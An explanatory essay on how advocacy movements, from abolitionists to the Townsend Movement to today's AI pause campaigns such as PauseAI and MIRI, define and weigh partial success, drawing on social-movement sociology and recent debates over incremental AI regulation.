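# How advocacy movements define and measure success when their goal is only partly achieved

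## What counts as partial success

Pause campaigns are groups that call for a halt to, or a ban on, the development of frontier AI, the most advanced artificial intelligence. Most of them formed or took up the cause in 2023, after OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4. By December 2026 none had obtained the halt it asks for, though governments and companies had taken smaller steps in that direction. Earlier movements, such as those for old-age pensions and against nuclear power, also had to decide how to judge results that fell short of their demands, and sociologists have argued since the 1970s over what "success" should mean for a movement.

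PauseAI's protests in May 2024 show why partial success is hard to judge. The volunteer network, which began in the Netherlands, demonstrated in several countries before a summit of governments in Seoul. PauseAI's *Theory of Change* calls for a worldwide halt to frontier AI development until people know how to do it "safely and under democratic control". The summit produced no halt, but sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, signed the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to name a level of risk it would find intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level.

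One PauseAI member could read this promise as a written admission by the industry that stopping might be necessary, while another could read it as a way for companies to look careful while they carried on. The facts of that week fit both readings. Attribution is a separate problem, which requires showing that an outcome would not have happened, or would have come later or been weaker, without the campaign. The order of events does not show that the demonstrators had anything to do with the promise.

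### The campaigns and what they ask for

Five organisations come up repeatedly in what follows.

| Campaign | Who they are | What they ask for |
|---|---|---|
| PauseAI | International network of volunteers with local groups, begun in 2023 | A global halt to frontier AI development until it can go ahead safely and under democratic control |
| PauseAI US | A separate American organisation with its own leadership | An international treaty that pauses frontier AI development |
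| ControlAI | Non-profit that started in Britain and lobbies legislators | A ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) | Research non-profit in Berkeley, California, which worked on the technical problem of AI safety for two decades before turning to policy and public argument | An international agreement that stops work towards superintelligence, with controls on AI chips to verify it |
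| Future of Life Institute (FLI) | Non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology | In a 2023 open letter, a pause of at least six months on training systems more powerful than GPT-4; in a 2025 statement, a prohibition on superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be built safely and strong public support for building it |

These demands overlap but differ, so whether an outcome counts as partial depends on whose demand it is scored against. A verified worldwide pause of six months would have met the demand of the 2023 FLI letter. The same pause would have been a partial outcome for PauseAI, which wants a halt that ends when a condition is met, not on a set date. A ban on superintelligence that left companies free to train anything weaker might satisfy ControlAI while falling well short of what PauseAI wants.

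### Goal, demand and partial outcome

Campaigners and journalists often conflate a movement's goal with its demand. The goal is the state of the world the movement ultimately wants. For the pause campaigns, it is roughly that nobody builds superintelligence before anyone knows how to make it safe. The demand is the specific thing the movement asks for in public, such as a treaty.

A movement can win its demand without achieving its goal, for instance if every major government signed a treaty and several then ignored it. It could also achieve the goal without winning the demand, if AI progress stalled for twenty years or if researchers solved the safety problem first. A demand may also be partly a means to something else, as PauseAI has said of its own.

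A theory of change links a movement's demand to its goal by setting out the steps by which its actions are supposed to bring about what it wants. In its published theory, PauseAI argues that companies and countries gain so much from being ahead that no single country is likely to stop alone, so the pause has to be international. It describes two routes. The first is a treaty that a small group of countries starts and others join, modeled on the agreements against blinding laser weapons and CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. PauseAI thinks this requires public awareness, then public support, and finally politicians who feel responsible. The second route is through the supply chain. Nvidia designs nearly all the chips used in large training runs, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, and TSMC depends on lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML. PauseAI argues that if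 any one of the three stopped, the whole industry would have to stop.

By this account, a law that slows laboratories in one country is worth little because the race goes on elsewhere, though it could matter a good deal if that country then opened treaty talks. A modest-looking restriction on what ASML may sell could be worth more than a strongly worded national statute. Someone with a different theory of change would rank these events differently without being wrong about what happened.

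A partial outcome is a change that moves toward what a movement demanded but does not fully meet it. It can fall short in four ways, and the Seoul commitments fell short in all four.

- Scope: the text covered sixteen companies, and within them only models that crossed a line each company would draw for itself.
- Duration: no training run stopped that day, and any later stop would last only until the company judged its safeguards adequate.
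- Bindingness: the commitments were voluntary.
- Enforcement: no outside body had the power to check compliance or to penalise a company that broke its word.

A measure can fall short in how binding it is, how well it is enforced, or how much it covers, and these shortfalls vary independently. For example, a statute can be fully binding and well enforced but apply to almost nothing, and a declaration that covers the whole world can have no binding force. A campaign that announces only that "a law has passed" has therefore told people that the measure is binding, but little about its enforcement or scope.

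### How sociologists have defined success

Most academic discussions begin with William Gamson's *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975). Gamson drew a random sample of 53 "challenging groups" active in the United States between 1800 and 1945 and judged each by two criteria, acceptance and new advantages. A group won acceptance if its opponents came to treat it as "a valid spokesman for a legitimate set of interests" (quoted in Giugni 1994, *The outcomes of social movements*). It won new advantages if the people it spoke for gained what it had been seeking, during the challenge or in its aftermath. This gives four possible outcomes, since a group could win both, acceptance only, new advantages only, or neither.

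| | Accepted | Not accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Won new advantages | Full response: 20 groups (38%) | Pre-emption: 6 groups (11%) |
| Did not win them | Co-optation: 5 groups (9%) | Collapse: 22 groups (42%) |

Co-optation here means that a movement wins recognition without the gains it sought, a narrower sense than in everyday speech. A government would co-opt PauseAI, for example, if it gave the group a permanent seat on an advisory board and changed nothing else. Pre-emption means that a movement makes gains without winning recognition, as would happen if the government imposed a strict licensing regime on AI companies but refused to meet any campaigners.

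Only eleven of the 53 groups ended in one of these mixed outcomes, but the cut-off for success makes it unsafe to infer that movements mostly win or lose outright. Fuller (2005) writes in *What Works?* that the 49 percent of groups Gamson counted as successful had achieved most or all of the new advantages they sought. A group that won a third of its programme was therefore counted in the same row as a group that won nothing. This cut-off hides much of what a pause campaign would call a partial outcome.

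Gamson used the scheme to find out which kinds of group do well. Groups with a single demand did better than groups with several, and centralised groups without factions did better than loose or divided ones. Groups that aimed to displace their opponents did worse. Jack Goldstone reanalysed the data in 1980 and found that organisation and tactics had no effect on success, and that broad national crises mattered instead. Later reanalyses partly supported Gamson, including one from 1992 that analysed three versions of the sample to allow for Goldstone's corrections. Giugni also notes that trade unions made up a large share of the sample, that one group's fate could depend on another's, and that Gamson did not separate success as observers measure it from success as members see it. The percentages are best read as an illustration of how the scheme works, since they are a poor base rate for a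 campaign about AI.

Gamson's scheme is also impractical for the pause campaigns, because he coded challenges that were over and these campaigns are still running. They have to decide whether to welcome a bill before the scheme can be applied.

Later writers objected mainly that the phrase "new advantages" covers too much. A legislature can pass the law a movement wants, but an agency may fail to apply it, and the people it was meant for may be no better off. Paul Schumaker's 1975 study of how governments respond to protest divided their responses into five levels, usually pictured as a ladder. *Conceptualising Success and Failure for Social Movements* (Saeed, 2009) gives a version with an example for each level, and each has an obvious counterpart for AI.

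| Level | General example | Counterpart for a pause campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Members testify at a legislative hearing | Campaigners brief a parliamentary committee |
| Agenda | A legislator introduces the desired bill | A bill to halt large training runs reaches the floor |
| Policy | The legislature adopts it | The bill becomes law |
| Output | Officials enforce it as the movement wished | Inspectors check data centres and stop violations |
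| Impact | The law has its intended consequences | Nobody trains the systems in question, at home or elsewhere |

Saeed illustrates the gap between the middle and the top with the American Voting Rights Act of 1965, which removed literacy tests and other devices that officials had used to keep Black citizens from voting. By the policy criterion, the civil rights movement had won. But Saeed cites James Loewen's research on elections in 1971, which found that white poll watchers in majority-Black districts had skimmed off a small share of the Black vote, enough to contribute to disappointing results for Black candidates. The movement used the Act mainly as a channel for further mobilisation.

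Schumaker's ladder handles two of the four shortfalls well, because it places a voluntary promise below the policy level and an unenforced law below output. It handles scope and duration less well, since a six-month ban and a permanent one are on the same rung if the legislature passed both. The rungs also have no weights, so the ladder can't be used to judge whether three hearings in three capitals are worth more than one narrow statute.

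Schumaker's ladder follows one demand through one government's response, so it also misses the changes movements sometimes make to the rules under which all later demands are heard. Herbert Kitschelt's 1986 comparison of movements against nuclear power in four Western democracies included such changes by distinguishing three kinds of gain. Procedural gains give a movement access to decisions, much like Gamson's acceptance. Substantive gains are changes in policy, close to Gamson's new advantages. Structural gains transform the political system itself. In 1995, Paul Burstein, Rachel Einwohner and Jocelyn Hollander added structural change to the top of Schumaker's ladder as a sixth rung.

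*The Political Consequences of Social Movements* (Amenta, Caren and colleagues, 2010) gives the clearest reason for ranking structural gains highly. Its main example is winning the vote, which helps a group once and then makes everything the group does afterwards more effective, because politicians now have to care what its members think. An ordinary spending programme provides benefits until somebody repeals it, and one-off symbolic gestures meant to reassure voters rank lowest. In AI policy, a permanent agency with legal power to stop a training run would be a structural gain in something like this sense, even if it stopped nothing in its first year.

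Hanspeter Kriesi and colleagues later subdivided substantive gains into proactive ones, which bring new advantages, and reactive ones, which prevent new disadvantages. Giugni (1998), in *Was It Worth the Effort?*, describes this as a refinement of Kitschelt. The distinction matters especially for pause campaigns because they aim to prevent something from being built, so nearly everything they could win is reactive. A reactive gain is an event that doesn't happen, which makes it hard to measure. An outsider can count old-age pension payments but not the training runs that companies quietly dropped.

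All the criteria so far measure success against the movement's own programme or government action on it. In a 1999 chapter of *How Social Movements Matter*, Edwin Amenta and Michael Young argue that a movement should instead be measured by the collective goods it produces. These are advantages for the whole group it claims to represent, from which people who never took part cannot easily be excluded. On this measure, the larger those benefits are, the greater the movement's favourable impact, whether or not they were part of its programme.

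Amenta and Young's main example is the Townsend Movement. In 1934 Dr Francis Townsend of California began to organise older Americans behind a plan to pay two hundred dollars a month to everyone aged sixty or over. A sales tax would fund it, and recipients had to stop working and spend the money within the month. The movement peaked at about a million members in 1936, but no legislature enacted the plan. In 1935, however, Congress passed the Social Security Act, which set up old-age insurance and helped the states pay for old-age assistance. Later amendments made it more generous to the aged. Under Gamson's criterion, the movement won no new advantages. But Frances Fox Piven and Richard Cloward suggested that it helped to bring about the Act, and if it did, Amenta and Young think it should count among the most influential challengers in American history. They leave open whether it did, and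 there is considerable room for doubt.

Amenta and Young's criterion also covers results worse than failure, which a scale from "nothing achieved" to "everything achieved" leaves out. In the 1934 race for governor of California, Upton Sinclair offered the aged fifty dollars a month but would not endorse the Townsend Plan. Frank Merriam, a conservative Republican, endorsed it, knowing that this committed a governor to nothing, and the movement backed him. That choice may have deprived older Californians of a real pension, though Amenta and Young leave that as an open empirical question. Acceptance may also bring little benefit. The movement wanted California's legislature to petition Congress for the plan, but such petitions did little for anyone's income. Charles Ragin, reanalysing Gamson's cases in 1989, accordingly treated access as something that may or may not lead to gains, not as a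 gain in itself.

A weakness of the collective-goods criterion, which its inventors acknowledge, is that somebody has to decide who the constituency is. The Townsend Movement's constituency was fairly clear. The pause campaigns speak for everyone alive, including people who want better medicines sooner and do not believe that AI threatens them. Whether a halt would be a collective good or a collective harm depends on how dangerous frontier AI is, which the campaigns and their opponents dispute. *Intricacies of Social Movement Outcome Research and Beyond* points out that a movement can be very good at reaching its own goals and still leave the public worse off. A critic would say that this describes the pause campaigns. No definition of success can settle that argument, so it helps to assess how far a campaign got towards its goal separately from whether the goal was a good one. The rest of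 this discussion covers only the first question.

### Direct benefit and follow-on effect

All these criteria omit the harm that a gain can do to a movement's later chances. The Narmada Bachao Andolan, an Indian movement, fought the construction of the Sardar Sarovar dam on behalf of people who stood to lose their homes and land. One of its major aims was to turn the World Bank against the project, and it succeeded. On the day the Bank withdrew, most scorecards would have shown a substantial gain. But according to Saeed, who follows the legal scholar Balakrishnan Rajagopal, the withdrawal left the movement without the one outside body that could put pressure on the Indian state. The movement could not hold the government back alone for long, and India's Supreme Court eventually approved the dam.

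So a partial measure has two kinds of value, and it is useful to write them as a sum:

value of a partial measure = direct benefit + (change in the chance of the full goal × value of the full goal)

The direct benefit is the good the measure does even if the movement never wins anything further. The follow-on effect is positive if the measure makes the full goal more likely and negative if it makes the goal less likely.

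Suppose, for illustration, that the full goal is worth 100 units and a modest reporting law is worth 1 unit in itself. If the law raises the chance of achieving the full goal by 2 percentage points, perhaps because officials get used to supervising AI companies, its total value is 1 + (0.02 × 100) = 3 units. If it lowers the chance by 2 points, perhaps because legislators decide they have dealt with the issue, its total value is 1 − (0.02 × 100) = −1 unit. The same law can therefore be a net gain or a net loss depending only on how it affects the chance of achieving the full goal. In this example, it breaks even if it lowers that chance by 1 point.

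That sensitivity comes from the ratio between the two values. If the direct benefit were 5 instead of 1, the same 2-point fall would still leave the law at +3. This is one reason people who agree about the facts can disagree sharply about a bill. If the main danger is that superintelligence ends human life, a law that required companies to file reports for two years beforehand has very little direct benefit, and its value depends almost entirely on what it leads to. If the main dangers are fraud or lost jobs, which a law can reduce by degrees, the direct benefit is large and the follow-on effect matters less.

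The older criteria can also be assessed by adding direct benefit and follow-on effects. Access and agenda, the lowest levels of Schumaker's scale, have no direct benefit for a pause campaign, since a hearing doesn't stop any training runs. Any value they have comes from their follow-on effects, and there is some evidence for these. Amenta and colleagues hold that getting an issue onto the agenda raises the probability of winning something for the constituency, and report that protest has most influence at that early stage. Gamson's co-optation likewise has value only if it leads to gains later. Pre-emption has an immediate direct benefit, but its follow-on effects could help or hurt the campaign.

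Two of the account's simplifications can mislead. It adds the full direct benefit whether or not the goal is eventually reached, although a reporting law would add little once a complete halt was in force. It also makes it easy to count delay twice. If a six-month slowdown gives safety researchers time they need, that belongs in the follow-on effect, because it changes the chance that superintelligence arrives before anyone can make it safe. The direct benefit includes only what the six months are worth on their own.

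The larger problem is the lack of direct evidence about how a partial measure changes the chance of achieving the full goal. Advocates can estimate a law's direct benefit from what companies do under it. But the full goal will be achieved once or never, and no poll or historical comparison can detect a two-point shift in its probability. People who argue about partial measures are mostly arguing about whether they raise or lower that probability. Nobody can observe this effect, so they have to infer it from how supporters behave after a small win or from what happened to earlier movements that accepted one.

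## The view that only the whole goal counts

One way to avoid the difficulty of estimating follow-on effects is to argue that a partial measure can hardly ever do more good than harm. Some campaigners believe that anything short of a worldwide halt has almost no direct benefit, and that its follow-on effect is negative because it reassures people and makes the work it regulates look respectable. Many also argue that a campaigner who asks for less than she thinks necessary misleads the people she is trying to persuade. Some opponents of slavery made a similar case in the 1820s, and some opponents of animal farming make it now. These claims are separate, and a person can accept one without the others.

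### Why half a halt might be worth nothing

A threshold goal produces its benefit only when a movement achieves it in full. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, argues in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026) that preventing superintelligence is a goal of this kind. He contrasts it with causes in which results are roughly proportional to effort. Campaigners who stop one coal plant leave the world slightly cooler. Opponents of abortion who get one state to outlaw it may prevent a thousand abortions a year, which they consider a solid accomplishment. But in Yudkowsky's view, stopping 5 percent of AI research would save no one and would only slightly delay everyone's death.

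This view rests on the thesis of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book he wrote with MIRI's president, Nate Soares. They argue that superintelligence built with anything like current techniques and understanding would lead to human extinction. If they are right, a two-year delay only postpones extinction, unless someone learns to control superintelligence in the meantime.

Yudkowsky also shares PauseAI's view that restraint in one country does little while the work goes on elsewhere, and he extends it to single companies. He expects that Google DeepMind's owners would replace Demis Hassabis if he tried to shut it down, and that if a government ruined one AI company, others would buy its unwanted chips. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its paper on AI governance therefore calls for a moratorium that covers every dangerous AI activity and is "lasting, global, and enforceable". According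 to MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its fifteen-article draft treaty, states could impose sanctions on a country developing superintelligence and, if other methods failed, carry out limited cyber or military operations against the facilities involved.

The value of a short delay depends on how long the safety problem takes to solve. In a 2023 article for TIME, Yudkowsky pointed out that AI had taken more than sixty years to reach its current abilities, and guessed that making superintelligence safe could take at least half as long. If it took thirty years, a six-month pause would cover less than 2 percent of that time.

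The main weakness of the threshold argument is that nobody knows whether researchers will need thirty years. Suppose they might need anything up to thirty years, with every length equally likely. Each year of delay then adds about 3 percentage points (1 ÷ 30) to the chance that they finish in time. If the full goal is worth 100 units, a two-year delay is worth nearly 7, all of it as a follow-on effect. When the threshold is uncertain, expected value can therefore rise gradually with each year of delay, even if only the full goal counts. But if researchers will certainly need thirty years and superintelligence is five years away, two more years are worth nothing. The disagreement is therefore largely about how likely a modest delay is to be enough.

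Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes here for himself, takes the risk of extinction seriously but still values partial reductions in it. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), he estimates how much a year's delay would have to lower the risk from uncontrolled AI to be worthwhile. About 0.75 percent of people die each year, and he puts the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from other causes, such as nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, at about 0.1 percent. Even if safe superintelligence would remove both dangers, a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from uncontrolled AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He thinks that would be easy for some years, though perhaps not for decades. He also cites an analysis by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that likewise depends on how fast the risk falls. Bostrom considers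 only people alive today and concludes that a slowdown of a few years is about the most that would benefit them, even if the initial risk is 99 percent.

Carlsmith works for one of the companies a halt would stop. He has not measured how fast delay reduces the risk, though Yudkowsky's figure of thirty years isn't based on measurement either.

This reply is less effective against the argument that work moves elsewhere. Carlsmith and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, both agree that restraint in one country can achieve only a limited amount. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China, and so would probably require an international deal. But if China refused, he would have American companies go as slowly as they could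 without losing, which makes sense only if some delay is better than none.

The threshold argument also weakens as the estimated danger falls. MIRI's treaty report, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), offers the same treaty to readers who put the chance of extinction at "only" 10 percent. The philosopher William MacAskill, responding to *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, writes that he knows nobody who believes both that the risk is 10 percent and that a global moratorium is the only viable way to lower it. Someone who puts the risk at 10 percent thinks humanity will probably survive without a halt. For that person, a law that cuts the risk to 8 percent is a substantial achievement even if no halt follows.

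### Whether weak measures reassure people

Britain banned its slave trade in 1807 but left some 800,000 people in slavery in its West Indian colonies. By the 1820s most leading abolitionists were asking Parliament for gradual emancipation. Elizabeth Heyrick argued in *Immediate, Not Gradual Abolition* (1824) that this request was ruining the cause.

Her best evidence came from the years after the slave trade was outlawed in 1807. Many people had earlier given up West Indian sugar in protest, but she believed that after the ban they concluded too readily that slavery itself would soon end, and went back to buying sugar. She also argued that strong feeling about an injustice is brief, so opponents gain most by delaying action until it fades. Talk of gradual emancipation therefore produces "gradual indifference", and she suspected that the idea had first come from a slaveholder. In 1824 she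 was already meeting people who were tired of the subject and wanted to leave it to Parliament. Moderation had not won any goodwill either, since the planters attacked gradual proposals as furiously as immediate ones.

Her account of the boycott is weaker than it looks. By her own dates, the boycott peaked about thirteen years before the ban, so many other causes could have contributed to its decline.

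Heyrick wrote that slavery "must be crushed at once, or not at all". She argued that gradual reform could not end slavery, because it would recover its strength faster than reformers could wear it down. This differs from Yudkowsky's argument, though it sounds similar, because abolition was not a threshold goal. Freeing half of the slaves would have been an enormous good in itself. Heyrick also doubted that the milder reforms on offer had much direct benefit. She said that colonial legislatures ignored the improvements Parliament recommended, and that planters took out their anger at the interference on the slaves.

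Gary Francione, a law professor at Rutgers University, wants to end all human use of animals. In *Animal Rights vs. Animal Welfare*, he likens the split between regulating animal use and abolishing it to the division over slavery in nineteenth-century America. In *A "Very New Approach" or Just More New Welfarism?* he argues that two hundred years of animal-welfare law have brought abolition no closer, and that people now exploit more animals, more horribly, than ever. He adds that people who think farmers treat animals well feel freer to eat them, and points to press reports of former vegetarians who had gone back to meat, though such reports can't show how common this is. The totals don't show what effect the laws had either, since the human population also grew enormously over those two centuries, and nobody can observe how many animals people would have eaten without the laws.

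Martin Balluch, an Austrian campaigner, makes the opposite prediction. In a reply published by his organisation, VGT (2008), he argues that people are "much more social than rational" and mostly fit in with the society around them, so a change in the law can alter behaviour that no argument would. By his account, a partial restriction could make the next one easier because people adjust to the first. Balluch and Francione disagree about how people behave after a small win, which experiments can test.

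### Whether support for a measure legitimises the activity

Reformers may also end up endorsing what they set out to stop, which would be worse than complacency. Heyrick feared that if Christians could tolerate slavery for one more year, they would come to tolerate it indefinitely. William Lloyd Garrison took the same view in the United States. In the first issue of his newspaper, *The Liberator*, in January 1831, he retracted his earlier support for gradual abolition. Garrison regarded slaveholding as a sin, and asking a sinner to stop gradually permits him to continue in the meantime.

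In AI, the main target of this criticism has been the responsible scaling policy. A company with such a policy promises to test its models for dangerous abilities and to hold back if it lacks the safeguards those abilities require. Anthropic published one in September 2023. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit founded by the safety researcher Paul Christiano, promoted the idea as a "pragmatic middle ground" between a moratorium and doing nothing.

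A month later, Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour of the AI company Conjecture attacked the policies in a forum post, *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*. They objected less to the policies' contents than to how outsiders interpreted support for them. When respected safety advocates endorse a scaling policy, they argued, politicians and journalists infer that companies can keep building more powerful AI in an acceptable way, and should do that instead of stopping. They say that people told them exactly this, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, used his company's policy to make a moratorium look like the most extreme version of an extreme position. Their evidence is their own conversations, and they don't say who they spoke to or how many people.

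Francione makes the most sweeping version of the claim, that welfare campaigns *necessarily* promote exploitation. His reason, given in *Why Welfare Reform Campaigns and Single-Issue Campaigns Necessarily Promote Animal Exploitation*, is that a campaign for larger cages needs the support of people who eat eggs, and they will join only if the organisers make them feel that buying the new kind of egg is compassionate.

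Critics of this view often point to Amnesty International, which opposes the torture of political prisoners even when it can't get them released. Francione and Anna Charlton answer in *Incremental Reform in the Human Context Is Not Analogous to Welfare Reform* that Amnesty demands an end to torture, and does not negotiate for shorter sessions or give awards to dictators who whip their prisoners slightly less often. They also argue that because most people think it is fine to use animals, a campaign against fur implies that wool and leather are acceptable. They say a campaign against one genocide doesn't excuse others in this way, since everyone already agrees that genocide is wrong.

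That last point applies fairly well to AI. Most people accept AI development by default, so a rule that applies only to models above a certain size could suggest that all smaller models are safe. But "necessarily" is too strong, because campaigners can say both that a rule is worth having and that what it permits is still dangerous. Whether the audience takes in both points is again an empirical question.

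The structure of a scaling policy is also a separate matter from who enforces it. Carlsmith thinks a sensible system of restraint would look much like a scaling policy, with standards that developers must meet before each new stage. But he thinks the law could reasonably forbid a company to proceed until a neutral third party certifies that it has met them. One commenter on Leahy and Alfour's post noted that Anthropic had just accepted a promise of $4 billion from Amazon, which gave it a strong reason to decide that its models hadn't yet reached the level that triggers stricter safeguards. This is a good objection to letting companies judge their own compliance, and it would hold even if the policies didn't legitimise anything.

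### Whether asking for less is dishonest

Leahy and Alfour's main charge was dishonesty. They had often encountered safety advocates who reasoned that a halt would be best but was infeasible, and that anyone who called for one would lose credibility on feasible measures, so it was better to keep quiet. In their view, concealing a belief in a way that predictably misleads people is lying, whatever the motive. They also argue that each expert who softens the message makes those who state it plainly look more isolated, which makes a halt seem less feasible.

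MIRI makes a more practical argument in its 2024 communications strategy. Legislators usually trade concessions until a bill is weak, and MIRI expects them to pass a strong enough law only if they understand that superintelligence would kill everyone, including their own children. By this reasoning, a campaigner who hides this belief to get a meeting withholds the only argument that might have persuaded them. Yudkowsky wrote in TIME that people who react sensibly to the danger deserve to hear how bad the situation is, and should not be told that a six-month moratorium will fix it.

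Scott Alexander's review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* points out that honesty and tactics coincide a little suspiciously well on both sides. MIRI and the incrementalists, who prefer cautious steps, each say what they sincerely believe, and each also think their own message is better publicity.

Critics of Leahy and Alfour's post made two good replies. First, a person who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour can campaign for $15 without deceiving anybody, so long as she doesn't hide her preference for $20. Second, some advocates who don't call for a halt may simply not believe in one, and calling them dishonest then treats an ordinary disagreement as a moral failing. Leahy and Alfour had accused Christiano of the "loudest silence" of all, but he published his view at about the same time. He thought that a global, lasting and well-enforced pause would significantly reduce the risk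 if the world were united behind that aim, but that the world was not united. In the meantime, he thought, governments should adopt domestic rules that would often lead to temporary pauses.

The demand for candour forbids concealment but allows support for small measures. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, backs three bills on AI chips that Amodei favours, while calling the best standard of conduct Anthropic has to offer "woefully inadequate".

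### Three different refusals

A campaigner can refuse to ask for less than the whole goal, refuse to accept less, or refuse to call anything less a success. People often assume that anyone who does one of these does all three. All the authors below refuse to call a partial measure a success, but they differ on whether campaigners should ask for one or accept one.

| Author | Asks for less? | Would accept less? |
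|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | No | Yes |
| MIRI | Yes, as a preparation for the halt | Yes, on the same terms |
| Leahy and Alfour | No | Unclear; they object mainly to concealment |
| Heyrick | No | Doubtful; she expected little benefit from it |
| Garrison | No | Yes, as the likely course of events |
| Francione | No | No |

Yudkowsky wrote that he had refused to sign the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter because it asked for too little, but in the same article he said that a six-month moratorium "would be better than no moratorium". More recently, when the proposers of an American ban on new data centres asked for his opinion, he told them that a superintelligence could kill people just as easily from another country. They later added a ban on exporting AI chips to countries without similar rules. He thinks his answer plausibly had some effect, and his pleasure at the result suggests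 that he sees some value in partial measures.

MIRI does seek partial gains, though people sometimes assume it dismisses them. In its 2024 strategy, it states that "nothing less" than a worldwide shutdown will do, but it also asks governments and companies for an "off-switch", meaning the controls over computing power that would let them halt dangerous work if they later chose to. An off-switch stops nothing by itself, so its value depends entirely on what it leads to later.

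Garrison wrote in 1831 that abolition would be gradual in the end, however urgently people demanded that it be immediate. He insisted that slavery ought to end at once, but had never predicted that it would. On this view, people who make an uncompromising demand are saying what is right, and perhaps trying to get more, but they can still accept partial gains.

Only Francione clearly refuses to accept less than the whole goal. According to the philosopher Jean Kazez in *Beneficence and Justice* (2008), he opposes California's Proposition 2, a ballot measure on the confinement of farm animals, and even long-standing statutes such as the Humane Slaughter Act and the Animal Welfare Act. She objects that the Animal Welfare Act, though inadequate, does give animals some very basic benefits. This objection is harder for Francione to answer than for Yudkowsky. Francione can't appeal to a threshold,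 because a hen with more room is better off today whatever happens to farming later. He and Charlton reply that cage-free barns still amount to torture, and that reformers tend to pick practices the industry already finds inefficient. If they are wrong about how little the hens gain, their case against reform depends on reform damaging the larger cause enough to outweigh that gain.

Whether a partial measure counts as a success depends on what it is compared with. In November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it to help develop later ones. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Olle Häggström (2026) assumes that six more generations of models remain before humans lose the ability to stop AI, and calculates that the waits would add 6 × 14 = 84 days. He writes that he would normally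 be delighted by three extra months of life, but he is not, because Amodei could have chosen to stop altogether. Comparing the waits with a complete stop is a fair way to judge Anthropic, but a campaign judging its own work needs to compare them with what Anthropic would have done without the pressure. By that standard, 84 days could be a real, if tiny, gain.

Häggström belongs to a group that wants AI companies to "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, defends this as the obvious choice for anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone. But if Yudkowsky is right that rivals would carry on, a complete stop at one company is only a partial measure globally, and most of its practical value depends on whether others follow. Geoffrey Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, makes the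 demand conditional on this. One company would pause its frontier training, move its researchers to safety and product work, and resume if nobody else paused.

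## The view that partial measures are steps towards the goal

Incrementalists usually agree that a law requiring AI companies to publish safety plans won't stop anyone from building superintelligence. They support it because they expect it to make a stronger law easier to pass, and because it may do some good in the meantime. Encode, an American non-profit, takes this approach. It co-sponsored SB 53, California's law on safety plans for frontier models, and campaigned for the RAISE Act, a similar law in New York.

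A partial measure could bring the full goal closer by creating institutions that later laws can build on, setting a precedent, or keeping campaigners motivated. It may also have a direct benefit.

### How one law can prepare the next

Political scientists speak of policy feedback when a law changes the politics that produce later laws. Suppose a state requires AI companies to report serious incidents. It will need an office to receive the reports, with staff who understand the technology. After two years the office has a record of what went wrong, which nobody outside the companies had before, and a legislator drafting a stricter bill can cite it. The staff now have a reason to defend the law and ask for it to be expanded, and so do any firms that audit the companies.

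Revanur is counting on something like this. In May 2026 she told 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives careers advice, that the main gain from the California and New York laws was that two well-resourced states were building the capacity to regulate AI, and could use it quickly if the federal government did nothing. She considered this more important than the safety plans, which many companies were already writing voluntarily. But she added that the gain depends on whether the states staff the enforcing offices with experts, and that states often have less expertise and weaker information security than the federal government.

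The new constituency's aims may also differ from the movement's. Critical Resistance (2022), an American group that seeks to abolish policing, warns that some civilian boards set up to oversee the police come to depend on the police for their existence. Firms that earn fees by auditing frontier models would be in a similar position. They might lobby for stricter audits but oppose a halt, because it would put them out of business.

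Precedent changes what people regard as normal. Once companies file reports under a statute, they find it harder to argue that the state has no business regulating how they develop models, and the dispute shifts to how much regulation there should be. Encode often takes something a few companies already do voluntarily and tries to make it compulsory for all. This lowers resistance, but the first law then changes little for the companies that were already doing it.

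The interviewer raised the concern with Revanur that a weak law in California would teach other legislatures to settle for one too. She replied that the Illinois legislature had just passed a bill requiring third-party audits, a requirement that California's legislators had dropped from SB 53. Revanur thinks other states find it easier to act once they have seen a governor sign an AI law and get credit for it. She even counts a defeat as a step. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stronger California bill that Encode had also co-sponsored. By her account, the campaign for that bill built the coalition and contacts that SB 53 later needed, and prompted Newsom to convene the expert commission whose recommendations became the core of the later law.

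This account is plausible but hard to check. Between the two bills, companies released "reasoning" models such as OpenAI's o3, and Revanur accepts that these had already made legislators anxious. She also says that SB 1047 may have made things worse by being too aggressive too soon. A failed bill could both help and hurt later ones, but if either effect is possible, the theory is little help to a campaigner deciding whether to introduce another.

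### Small wins and motivation

The best-known account of how modest successes keep people going is the psychologist Karl Weick's *Small Wins* (1984), which defines a small win as "a concrete, complete, implemented outcome of moderate importance". Weick starts from research on stress, which finds that people get worse at difficult tasks as they become more agitated, because their attention narrows and they fall back on the habits they learned first. Campaigners who describe a problem as enormous may therefore leave people less able to solve it. Pursuing a small win reduces the task to something people are confident they can do, and failing will do them little harm.

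Weick also argues that a small win attracts allies and money, and that opponents often overlook it or decide that it isn't worth a fight. When William Ruckelshaus became the first head of the US Environmental Protection Agency, he set aside his mandate to clean up everything. He found an obscure law, some eighty years old, that allowed him to act on water pollution, and on the agency's first day he announced lawsuits against five large cities. Quick progress on water pollution gave the agency a base for a long series of later successes.

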